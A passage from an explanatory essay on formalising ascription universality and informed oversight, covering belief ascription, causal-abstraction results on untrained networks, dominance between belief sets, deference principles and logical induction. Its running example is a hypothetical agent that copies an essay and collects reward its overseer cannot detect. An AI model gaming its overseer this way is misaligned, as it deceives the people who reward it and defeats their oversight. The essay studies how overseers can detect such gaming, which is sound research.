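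One possible fix is to limit the translation's length too. Suppose an interpreter claims that a junk program knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that these answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. There are fewer than 2^201 possible translations of 200 bits or less. Each turns the junk program's output into one list of answers, and the chance that a given list is entirely correct is 1 in 2^1000. The chance that any of them works is therefore below 2^−799. If a translation this short gives all the right answers, the program almost certainly contained information about them.

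The definition needs to limit both the translation's running time and its length. A short translation with unlimited time could test numbers for primality itself, making any program appear able to identify primes. A fast translation of unlimited length could contain a table of every answer and look them up.

Even together, limits on the translation's length and running time fail for single facts. They can help to show that a program knows about primes in general, but not that it knows 113327 is prime, since a translation with that one answer stored in it is both short and fast. Overseers often need to know about single facts, such as whether a particular computer design contains a backdoor.

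The limits may also exclude real knowledge. Suppose a system keeps its notes in a strong cipher. Anyone with the 256-bit key can read them quickly, but finding the key by trial and error is infeasible. If the limits include the computation needed to find a translation, the notes contain no beliefs, even if the system acts on them every day. If the limits exclude that computation, interpreters can search as long as they like for a translation that gives the answers they want. A system that reads its own notes must contain the key in some form, so an overseer with full access might be able to recover it, though well-obfuscated code could make this very hard.

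Christiano describes a similar difficulty with a program that simulates a room atom by atom, where inferring facts about the people in the room from the atoms may take a lot of computation. A translation that takes little computation is therefore a useful sign that the program, rather than the interpreter, supplied the belief, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

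Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face a practical version of Putnam's problem. Many use *causal abstraction*, which treats a network as carrying out a simple algorithm if changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes in the algorithm. The comparison requires an *alignment map*, which matches each of the algorithm's variables to a location in the network's activity.

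In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when this map can be arbitrarily complex. In their main test on language models, the model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. It then outputs the other person's name.

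To test whether a model uses this algorithm, the researchers run it on two texts with different givers. At a middle layer, they replace the part of the activity that supposedly holds the variable in one text with the same part from the other. If the model works like the algorithm, it should now answer with the other name. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

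The simplest maps pick out individual neurons. Linear maps, which most researchers use, can also find information spread over many neurons, as long as it lies along straight directions in the space of possible activity. Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps, which are small neural networks that can be run backwards.

The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the researchers could fit the algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The fit was worse for the small models after full training. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage they tested. Linear maps came close to a perfect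 fit only once the model had finished training.

This is possible because the map can do the task itself. The middle layer's activity still contains enough information to recover the whole text, so the map can compute who the giver is. Some pattern of activity in that layer will also make the rest of the model output the required name, and the map can learn to produce that pattern. The model then only has to preserve the text and be able to output either name.

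The paper also proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any network. Two are the assumptions just described, that each layer preserves its input and can lead to every output. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task. The last assumption excludes the untrained models, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments. For networks that perform the task, the theorem comes close to Putnam's weaker claim about objects with the right outward behaviour.

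These results also bear on Chalmers's 1996 reply. Each swap tests a counterfactual: what the model would output if the variable had a different value. The non-linear maps passed these tests on models that could not do the task, so counterfactual tests don't rule out an empty interpretation if the map is flexible enough. Chalmers's condition about parts would exclude these maps, because they mix the activity of many neurons before assigning any of it to a variable. For the same reason, it would also exclude linear maps, which much of what researchers think they have learned about networks depends on.

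The flexible maps had limits. When the researchers tested a map on texts with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Much of what it had learned evidently concerned the names it was trained on. Testing on new cases is therefore a good practical check for a map that supplies too much of the result itself. In another experiment, with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, one of the three algorithms never fitted more than about half the time under any map. The researchers attribute this to their map being too small.

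Restricting researchers to linear maps would avoid the worst of the problem, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They are somewhat inclined to trust the linear maps here, because the fit improved as the model did, but say they cannot justify this formally.

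### What behaviour leaves open

Interpreters who have only a system's behaviour are in a worse position. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, an explanation of the agent is any pair for which

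p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So even a complete record of what a chess program does in every position is compatible with a goal of winning, losing or arranging its pawns in a pleasing pattern.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simpler explanations does not help an interpreter find the right one. Given the program's moves, it is equally simple to say that it wants nothing and moves out of habit, that it wants to make exactly those moves and always succeeds, or that it wants to avoid those moves and always picks the worst option. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct explanation also produces an explanation of about the same length, with the opposite goal.

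The proof covers only part of their case, and it assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation of a human is longer than the silly ones because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

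Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns rewards, but the same construction works for beliefs. One can describe a competent chess program as having only false beliefs about the board and always acting on the opposite of what it believes, and its behaviour would be exactly the same. They say that interpreters need *normative assumptions* to exclude such readings, meaning assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a sensible way of pursuing it. No observation of the agent can supply these. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share many of them. The need for these assumptions supports the commenter who told Christiano that his procedures prescribe beliefs to a system instead of discovering them.

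### Why arbitrary beliefs do little harm

Christiano can accept much of this. Asked about the program that adds two numbers, he replied that the most natural definition would let a procedure ascribe any fixed beliefs, including beliefs about which operations will please God. These beliefs don't make a system harder for an overseer to match. A system becomes hard to match only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

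This answers the problem about the chess program with only false beliefs, since an overseer will easily do better. It also covers fixed beliefs that happen to be true. Suppose one program prints "P equals NP" and another prints "P does not equal NP". (The unsolved question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) One of the programs is right, but an undecided overseer is no worse informed than either, because nobody has a reason to trust either printout.

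The reply doesn't cover beliefs that the procedure makes accurate. Suppose a procedure spends a year running a powerful theorem prover on every mathematical question, then ascribes the results to whatever program it examines. These beliefs are not arbitrary, and anyone who understood the procedure would expect them to be right. If this procedure counted as reasonable, the overseer of a program that adds two numbers would need to know everything the theorem prover could prove in a year. The definition still needs a rule that excludes this procedure.

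A limit on computing time is most useful in this case. Christiano wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. If a computation takes 1,000 hours and a translation of its results takes 10, then an overseer with 1,100 hours can run both and still has 90 hours to study the result. The interpreter may have supplied some of the knowledge, but the overseer has enough time to supply it too. It would not have time for a year of theorem proving to oversee one addition. The limit therefore keeps the overseer's task manageable, though it does not define belief. The overseer would still have to find the right translation among all those it has time to run, which is the problem of bridging hypotheses.

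### Conditions on an acceptable reading

A 2021 restatement of the definition replaces the word "belief" with pieces of information, written as sentences, that shape what a system does. A sentence counts only if the system's actions causally depend on it. Without this condition, an interpreter could include any number of irrelevant facts. Under this condition, the program that always prints "Yes" has no information about Fermat's Last Theorem, because nothing about the theorem affects what it prints.

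However, the restatement doesn't specify a theory of causation, and the hard cases depend on which theory is used. For mathematical truths, the condition again requires logical counterfactuals. It also excludes information that a system has stored but not yet acted on. And the experiments on untrained networks show that a flexible map can make a variable appear to have the right causal effects.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for language models. They apply them to a pattern in a model's activity together with a *probe*, a separate program that reads the pattern and reports whether the model treats a sentence as true. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

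- Accuracy: the probe's reports are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: the reports fit together logically, and rewording a sentence does not change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activity works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern, in the way one would rely on a belief, when it produces its output.

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence is not enough either, because other properties are almost as consistent as truth. For example, a probe that picks out what most Westerners believe could pass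 many tests of coherence.

Uniformity and use limit the interpreter more. If one probe has to work for cities, plants and arithmetic, it has less room to store separate answers. Researchers can test for use by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends taking an umbrella into the rain. After researchers alter its activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, it recommends a newspaper instead.

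These conditions are good for deciding whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model, but they are too strict for defining what an overseer must know. A model might represent truth in different ways for different subjects, and there is some evidence that language models do. Such a model would do poorly on uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe as a practical requirement that keeps the representation useful to people. An overseer would still need to know what information the model has about each subject. Accuracy is also hard to test on the questions that matter most to an overseer, because the test requires people to know the answers already.

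Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a general theory of what internal states mean. The philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers asks the same question about AI systems, given all the facts about their algorithms and any relevant facts about their surroundings. He wants a *thought log*, a running record of a system's goals, judgments and degrees of confidence. The log must distinguish these attitudes, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

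Most theories of meaning that Chalmers discusses rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on the further processing and behaviour it drives. Like mutual information, the information principle cannot handle fixed facts such as Fermat's Last Theorem. The use principle can handle the program that always prints "Yes", since the program does nothing related to numbers with its answer.

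Researchers can combine probes with interventions. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, they trained a network on the board game Othello and built probes that could detect from its activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. The probes had shown that the activity correlated with the tile, and the intervention showed that the network used that activity to choose its moves.

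A complete theory of this kind would settle how to read a system before anyone looked at it, so interpreters could no longer choose a reading to get the answers they wanted. This would be the best way to make "reasonable" precise. Chalmers says no theory is close to complete. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several readings open.

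Overseers have to train a standard probe separately for each proposition, so they can only test propositions that someone has already thought of. For example, an overseer could train a probe to detect whether an essay copies a particular book, but would first have to suspect that book.

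## What it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another

Once a procedure has ascribed beliefs to a network, someone has to compare them with the overseer's stated beliefs. The obvious standard is accuracy, by which one set of beliefs is better informed than another if it is closer to the truth on every question.

Even a person with strictly more evidence fails this standard. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and it shows 1. A player who learns only that the number is odd will raise her probabilities for 1, 3 and 5 from 1/6 to 1/3 and lower the rest to 0. She is now more accurate about 1, 2, 4 and 6, but less accurate about 3 and 5. Christiano points out in *Towards formalizing universality* that learning a true fact will almost certainly push some beliefs the wrong way.

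Adding up the errors over all six numbers gives a more sensible result, because the player's total squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.67. But a player who declares "it's a 1" without looking gets a perfect total of 0, even though she isn't well informed. Computing the total also requires the right answers, which an overseer usually lacks. Comparing each side's evidence would leave out what each side infers from it. Christiano would have liked to compare what each side *knows*, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief to use, so he asked instead whose estimates a third party would trust enough to adopt.

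### The definition of dominance

Christiano says that 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼², from the perspective 𝔼, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols have the following meanings:

- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the two sets of beliefs under comparison. Each is an infinite table with an estimate for every quantity, so 𝔼¹[X] is the estimate of X in the first table.
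- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. A yes-or-no question counts as a quantity that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the estimate of it is then a probability.
- 𝔼 is the perspective: the expectations of an observer who is uncertain about X and also about what the two tables contain.
- Φ is a piece of information about the tables, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after she learns Φ. The right side is what she then expects 𝔼¹'s estimate of X to be. Suppose she learns that 𝔼¹'s estimate of tomorrow's rainfall is about 5 millimetres and 𝔼²'s is about 20. If 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², her own estimate will be about 5. Because the equation must hold for every Φ, nothing she could learn about 𝔼² would make her estimate differ from what she expects 𝔼¹'s to be.

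Christiano uses "nice" to mean, roughly, that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". The second condition limits how much Φ can reveal. A statement about the tables is open if, whenever it is true, someone could confirm it by looking up finitely many entries, each to finitely many decimal places. For example, "𝔼¹'s estimate of the rainfall is strictly between 4 and 6 millimetres" is open. "𝔼¹'s estimate is exactly 5 millimetres" is not, because the next decimal place could always differ. "The two tables agree on everything" is not open either, since confirming it would take infinitely many look-ups.

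### Two forecasters and three coins

Someone tosses three fair coins, and X is the number of heads. Ana sees only the first two coins, and Ben sees only the first. An observer sees none of the coins but knows who has seen which. To estimate X, Ana counts the heads she sees and adds 0.5 for the coin she can't see. Ben does the same but adds 1 for his two unseen coins.

| First coin | Second coin | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Observer's estimate after hearing both |
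|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails | Heads | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Heads | Tails | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Heads | Heads | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The observer ends up with Ana's estimate in every row. If her information is vaguer, she learns only that the truth lies in some group of rows. Her estimate equals Ana's within each row, so their averages over the group are equal too. For example, if she learns only that Ben's estimate is about 2, she expects 2 heads and expects Ana's estimate to be 2 on average. The same reasoning works for any other quantity that depends on the coins, because Ana's estimate is always what the observer would think if she had seen the first two coins. So Ana dominates Ben. The reverse isn't true, because if the observer learns that Ana's estimate is about 2.5, she expects 2.5 heads, while Ben's estimate is 2.

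Ana can still do worse than Ben on a particular toss. If the coins land heads, tails, heads, Ben's estimate of two heads is exactly right and Ana's is off by 0.5. This doesn't count against dominance, because the observer could not have predicted it from the two tables.

Suppose Ben also looks at the third coin, without telling anyone. His estimate is now the number of heads on the first and third coins plus 0.5. If the observer learns that his estimate is about 2.5, she knows that both of his coins landed heads, and she expects 2.5 heads in total. But she expects Ana's estimate to be only 2: 1 for the first coin, 0.5 on average for the second, and 0.5 for the third, which Ana didn't see. The two sides of the equation differ, so Ana no longer dominates Ben.

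Dominance fails in the same way when one forecaster knows far more than the other. Suppose Ana sees the first 99 of 100 coins and Ben sees only the last. Ana's estimate of the number of heads will almost always be far better than Ben's. But if the observer learns from Ben's estimate that his coin landed heads, she expects 50.5 heads and expects Ana's estimate to be 50. The overseer of the plagiarised essay was in Ana's position. It knew more than the agent about nearly everything but lacked the one fact that mattered, and dominance correctly counts this as a failure.

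### Knowing everything the observer knows

Suppose the observer peeks at the third coin, which nobody saw in the earlier case, and sees heads. Let X be 1 if that coin landed heads and 0 otherwise, and let Φ give her no information. Her estimate of X is 1, but she knows that Ana's is 0.5. Ana therefore no longer dominates Ben, although neither Ana's beliefs nor Ben's have changed.

This happens with any fact the observer knows. If she is certain that X is 1, the left side of the equation is 1, so she must also expect 𝔼¹'s estimate to be 1. No probability exceeds 1, so her expectation can be 1 only if she is certain that 𝔼¹ is also certain. To dominate any set of beliefs, 𝔼¹ must know everything 𝔼 knows, so it matters a great deal whose perspective 𝔼 represents.

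A commenter on Christiano's essay found this requirement too strong. The observer might have just thought of a random number, and it seems unreasonable that an overseer should have to know it. The commenter proposed a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Under this condition, the observer doesn't have to adopt 𝔼¹'s estimate, but once she has heard it, learning anything more about either table must not change her mind about X. The random number is no longer a problem, because both sides equal the number she thought of. A forecaster who always guesses 10 per cent too high would also meet the condition, since the observer could correct for that.

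Christiano replied with a counterexample. Let Y be a bit (0 or 1) that the observer knows but 𝔼¹ does not incorporate. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two hard-to-estimate quantities that 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² incorporate but the observer does not know. Finally, let X = Z[Y].

Suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to hold 0 or 100 euros, and both forecasters have looked inside both. A coin toss has decided which box the observer will receive, and only she knows that it is box 1. X is the amount she will get. If box 0 is empty and box 1 holds 100 euros, 𝔼¹ estimates X at 50, because it doesn't know which box is hers. From this estimate, the observer can tell that exactly one box holds money but not which, so her estimate is also 50. If she then learns that 𝔼² estimates that box 1 holds about 100 euros, her estimate rises to 100. The weaker condition therefore fails, even though 𝔼¹ knew what was in box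 1 just as well as 𝔼² did, and it would fail even if 𝔼² were an exact copy of 𝔼¹.

The weaker condition therefore still requires 𝔼¹ to know Y, and Y could be any fact the observer knows. One could weaken the condition further by letting the observer see all of 𝔼¹'s table before asking whether 𝔼² adds anything. That would handle the boxes, because the contents of box 1 are in 𝔼¹'s table, but the observer would then be combining the facts herself. A training process rewards a network according to the overseer's own estimate, so it wouldn't help if someone else could work out a better estimate from the overseer's other answers.

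### Why hard-coded answers don't earn trust

Two programs can give the same output even though an observer should trust only one of them. For example, one program might test whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, then print 1 if it is prime and 0 if not, while another prints 1 for any input. Both print 1 when given 113327, which is prime.

An observer who hasn't checked might give X a probability of 0.17, since roughly that fraction of odd numbers this size are prime. She doesn't know what the dividing program will print, but she expects it to be right, so her estimate of its output is also 0.17. If she learns that it printed 1, she becomes certain that the number is prime. The equation therefore holds for this program. It fails for the other program because she already knows that program prints 1, so the right side is 1 while the left side is still 0.17.

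This is why Christiano says that dominance is a property of *descriptions* of 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². In the formula, 𝔼¹ stands for "whatever this computation returns" and can't be replaced with the list of numbers it happens to return. Once the observer has done the divisions herself, she will agree with both programs about 113327, so the verdict on dominance can change with what she knows.

The observer in this example is uncertain about arithmetic. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1. An observer who obeyed it would already know the result of every computation that finishes, and could learn nothing about mathematics from an overseer. The definition of dominance therefore needs a theory of how to be reasonably uncertain about facts that follow from what one already knows.

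### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of Christiano's condition for decades, with one expert and no rival. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of *reflection*, which treats a person's own future beliefs as the expert. Under this principle, someone who learns that she will be 70 per cent confident of rain tomorrow should be 70 per cent confident now. In 1988 Haim Gaifman wrote about *expert functions*, sets of probabilities that a person adopts as her own once she learns them. *Deference Done Right* (Pettigrew and Titelbaum, 2014) lists other candidates for the expert, including highly rational agents and objective chances.

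Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, group these principles together under the name Reflection. If π is a person's probabilities, P is the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ is a particular set of probabilities, Reflection is the condition

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

The dot stands for any statement. Dominance is roughly this condition for 𝔼¹, strengthened so that it still holds after the observer hears about 𝔼².

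Reflection fails if the expert might be *modest*, which means less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues describe a case like the following, though the doctors are added here. A patient either has an infection or does not, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. If there is an infection, the better-informed doctor is Ada, who is 90 per cent confident of it. If there isn't, the better-informed doctor is Bo, who gives infection a probability of 20 per cent. If the observer learns that Ada is the expert, she can be certain that the patient has an infection, but Reflection requires her to be only 90 per cent confident, as Ada is. Ada isn't certain because she doesn't know that she is the better-informed doctor.

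A popular repair, called New Reflection, tells the observer to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning who the expert is:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ).

Ada would then be certain of the infection, and the conflict would disappear. But this repair accepts experts who are reliably wrong. Suppose Ada is the expert if there is an infection, and Bo is the expert if there isn't. Ada thinks an infection is 20 per cent likely, while Bo thinks it is 80 per cent likely. After learning who the expert is, everyone works out the truth and agrees, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet anyone who let this expert choose which side of an even bet on the infection to take would lose every time.

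Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. In their view, deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's probabilities settle it rather than one's own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every threshold t,

where E(X) is the expert's estimate and E_π is the person's own expectation. Someone who learns that the expert's estimate is at least t must have an estimate of at least t herself, but she needn't match it. In the first case with the doctors, learning that the expert is at least 90 per cent confident makes the observer certain, which Total Trust permits.

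| Condition | Modest expert (90% if infected, 20% if not) | Wrong expert (20% if infected, 80% if not) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's estimate matches one's own on average | Rejects | Accepts |
| Reflection | Rejects | Rejects |
| New Reflection | Accepts | Accepts |
| Total Trust | Accepts | Rejects |
| Dominance | Rejects | Rejects |

Dominance has the same difficulty as Reflection. If 𝔼¹ is the modest expert, the observer becomes certain of the infection when she learns that 𝔼¹'s estimate is about 0.9. The equation fails even before she learns anything, because she thinks infection is 50 per cent likely and expects the expert's probability to be 55 per cent. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a large team of people and AI systems can hardly be certain how it would answer every question, or that its answers are the ones to trust. If its doubts resemble Ada's, it can't dominate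 even a program that has no information.

Christiano's formula avoids a mistake in an earlier attempt to define trust. Dorst had conjectured that anyone who trusted an expert's probabilities for all yes-or-no questions, including conditional ones, would also be willing to let the expert make every decision. He and his colleagues found a counterexample with three possible situations, to which the observer gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet wins 29 in the first situation, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. Whichever probabilities the expert turns out to have, the expert expects to gain from the bet and will accept it. The observer expects to lose 0.26, although she trusts the expert about every yes-or-no question. Total Trust and dominance both cover quantities such as the winnings from a bet, so they exclude this expert.

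Dorst and colleagues show that Total Trust holds exactly when the observer expects the expert's estimates of every quantity to be at least as accurate as her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. (A measure is reasonable if people expect to score best by reporting what they really think.) In the die example, learning "odd" made the player less accurate about 3. But before she knew whether the number was odd or even, she would have expected the news to reduce her squared error about 3 from 0.139 to 0.111. We can therefore compare beliefs by how accurate an observer expects them to be on every question, even though better-informed beliefs won't always turn out more accurate on each one.

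This suggests a weaker form of dominance, in which the observer totally trusts 𝔼¹ whatever she learns about 𝔼². It would allow for modest overseers, but the proofs cover only finitely many possible situations, and Christiano's tables are infinite. The overseer would still need to know what the observer knows, because the observer wouldn't want to hand over a decision to someone who lacks a relevant fact.

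In ordinary life, people get around this last requirement by deferring only on some questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom it makes sense to trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. In the example with the boxes, the observer could defer to 𝔼¹ about what the boxes contain and use her own knowledge of which box is hers. But someone has to choose the questions in advance, and an overseer may not know which questions bear on whether an output is good.

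### Questions about the overseer's own beliefs

Christiano warns that the definition becomes "particularly tricky" if X depends on how 𝔼¹ or 𝔼² behaves. For example, let X be 1 if 𝔼¹'s estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the observer learns that the estimate is below 0.5, she knows that X is 1. If she learns that it is 0.5 or higher, she knows that X is 0. She disagrees with 𝔼¹ in both cases, so no 𝔼¹ can satisfy the equation for this X.

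Christiano calls continuity in the product topology the minimum plausible condition for avoiding such paradoxes. Requiring Φ to be open isn't enough, because "the estimate is below 0.5" is an open property. Excluding every X that mentions the overseer would remove the paradox but also rule out important questions, such as whether a plan will succeed only because the overseer overrates it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for a closely related case. The algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these as it computes for longer. The observer of the two programs needed this kind of uncertainty about mathematics. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices and satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, which means roughly that no trader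 with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits from those prices.

Reasoners of this kind can learn to trust results before they can prove them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, compares them to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. After verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy began to trust later ones, even those he could not prove. An observer could come to trust an overseer's mathematical answers in a similar way.

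The 2017 paper also considers whether such a reasoner trusts its own future beliefs. Such trust is similar to dominance, with the reasoner's later beliefs as 𝔼¹ and its present beliefs as both 𝔼 and 𝔼². The paper first shows that the reasoner's present probability for a statement roughly equals the probability it expects to have later, but this isn't enough for trust. A reasoner that is now 50 per cent confident of a statement might expect to discover the truth and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability would still be 50 per cent, as with the doctors who are always wrong.

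A stronger condition would be that, on learning that its future probability for a statement is above p, the reasoner now gives the statement a probability of at least p. That goes wrong for statements like "my future probability for this statement will be below 80 per cent", which is false whenever the future probability is above 80. The paper replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

𝔼_now[1(φ) · Ind_δ(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p · 𝔼_now[Ind_δ(P_later(φ) > p)].

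Here φ is the statement, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if not. Ind_δ is a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the future probability goes from p to p + δ. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks over time". If Ind_δ jumped from 0 to 1, dividing both sides by the expectation on the right would give back the stronger condition.

Suppose p is 80 per cent and δ is 10 percentage points. The gradual weight is then 0.5 for a future probability of 85 per cent, but only 0.001 for one of 80.01 per cent. The reasoner's probabilities for the paradoxical statement approach 80 per cent over time, so both sides of the inequality approach zero and the paradox causes no problem. *Logical Induction* requires its traders' trades to vary continuously with the market prices for the same reason.

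Replacing Φ in Christiano's definition with a gradual weight might therefore handle some self-referential quantities, provided that approximate equality is good enough. The results on logical induction alone wouldn't make the definition usable, because they hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long the reasoner takes to converge, and an overseer needs to be right about the output it is judging now. The algorithm also uses computing resources inefficiently.

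### Errors that nobody can predict

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a less formal notion, *epistemic efficiency*. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to a person in some domain if the person can't predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. For example, someone who estimates every roll of a fair die at 3.5 is efficient relative to anyone who hasn't seen how the die landed.

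Dominance implies something similar for an observer who can also consult 𝔼². In the first coin example, Ben's estimates were efficient relative to an observer who had seen nothing, but an observer who heard Ana's estimate could tell whether Ben's was too high or too low. Hearing Ben's estimate did not reveal any such bias in Ana's.

This definition applies to informed oversight, where the aim was a reward that is an efficient estimate of an output's quality relative to the agent. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² the agent's, and X the true quality of an essay. Suppose the observer learns that the agent is almost certain its essay is copied. If the overseer dominates the agent, the observer expects the overseer's rating to be as low, on average, as her own estimate of the essay's quality. The agent's information then gives her no reason to expect the essay to get more reward than it deserves.

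Dominance is stricter than this purpose requires. An overseer that added exactly one point to every rating would violate the equation, because the observer could predict the direction of its error. But every essay would get the same extra point, so the agent would gain nothing by copying.

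## Ascription universality: the definition and its idealisations

Dominance compares only two sets of beliefs, but an overseer has to do well against every reasonable interpretation of the system it judges, and against whatever system its developers train next. *Towards formalizing universality* adds these two requirements one at a time.

The first step involves a single computation C and overseer A. Let L be a language in which people can question A, such as English. A's answers make up a table of stated beliefs, 𝔼ᴬ. A *epistemically dominates* C, relative to 𝔼 and L, if 𝔼ᴬ dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to C. That is, the dominance equation must hold when 𝔼¹ is 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼² is any of these sets.

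The second step lets the overseer vary with the computation. A family of question-answering systems, A[·], has a member A[C] for each computation C. The family is *ascription universal*, relative to 𝔼 and L, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

If C is the essay-writing agent, one procedure might infer its beliefs from its text, and another from how its choice of paragraphs depends on the books in the library. When someone asks A[C] in English whether the third paragraph comes from another book, the observer must still adopt its answer after learning the result of either procedure. A[C] fails if it lacks this information, or if it has it but leaves it out of its answers, because only its stated answers count.

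Christiano considered a narrower definition covering only programs that search for a rule that fits past data and then apply it to new cases. Trained networks have this form. He kept the general version partly because such a search can be hidden inside a larger computation. In a big enough group of people, for instance, ideas compete and spread, and those that survive might be systems with beliefs of their own. He also saw no easy way to simplify the definition by narrowing its scope.

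### How much stronger the overseer may be

No fixed A can dominate every computation. Suppose A can spend at most 1,000 hours on a question. A program that spends 10,000 hours searching for the factors of a large number will sometimes find factors that A cannot, and an observer who knows how the program works will trust it over A. The same problem arises with a longer search if A's limit is raised, so A[C] has to grow with C.

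Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, by analogy with a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how large a gap he had in mind, he gave two targets, in which a budget limits how much work the tree of people can do. First, *max-HCH* (a version of HCH that uses perfect optimisation) with a budget of kn should dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Second, HCH with advice and a budget of kn should dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n.

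A constant factor matters because A[C] is itself a computation that someone may want to oversee. If k is 3 and C takes 1,000 hours, A[C] takes 3,000 and A[A[C]] takes 9,000. If the overseer instead needed the square of C's time, A[C] would take a million hours and A[A[C]] a trillion.

A comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* questions whether a constant factor is realistic. To match a computation, HCH may have to understand how it works, which could require disentangling convoluted algorithms and developing new theory to explain them. The comment's example is an automated theorem prover that guides its search with a rough solution to the problem of uncertainty about mathematics. HCH might need a good theory of that uncertainty to understand what the prover was doing. The time this takes could grow much faster than the prover's running time.

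Another commenter suggested that HCH might, for some purposes, treat any computation it cannot understand within kn steps as problematic. That would keep the number of steps small, but like Dai's proposal to reject whatever the overseer cannot follow, it gives up competitiveness. Christiano's target is therefore an unproven hope about how the number of steps needed to understand a computation grows.

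### What perfect optimisation supplies for free

In the *idealised* version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so the same overseer oversees every computation of that complexity without looking inside any of them. This seems possible only because the idealised overseer can find the best item in any set without using any compute.

One of Christiano's candidates shows how this might work. Use HCH to implement two functions, Info and Answer. Info scores how helpful a piece of advice a would be for a question Q, and Answer responds to Q with the advice in hand. Then define

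A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*), where a* = argmax Info(a, Q).

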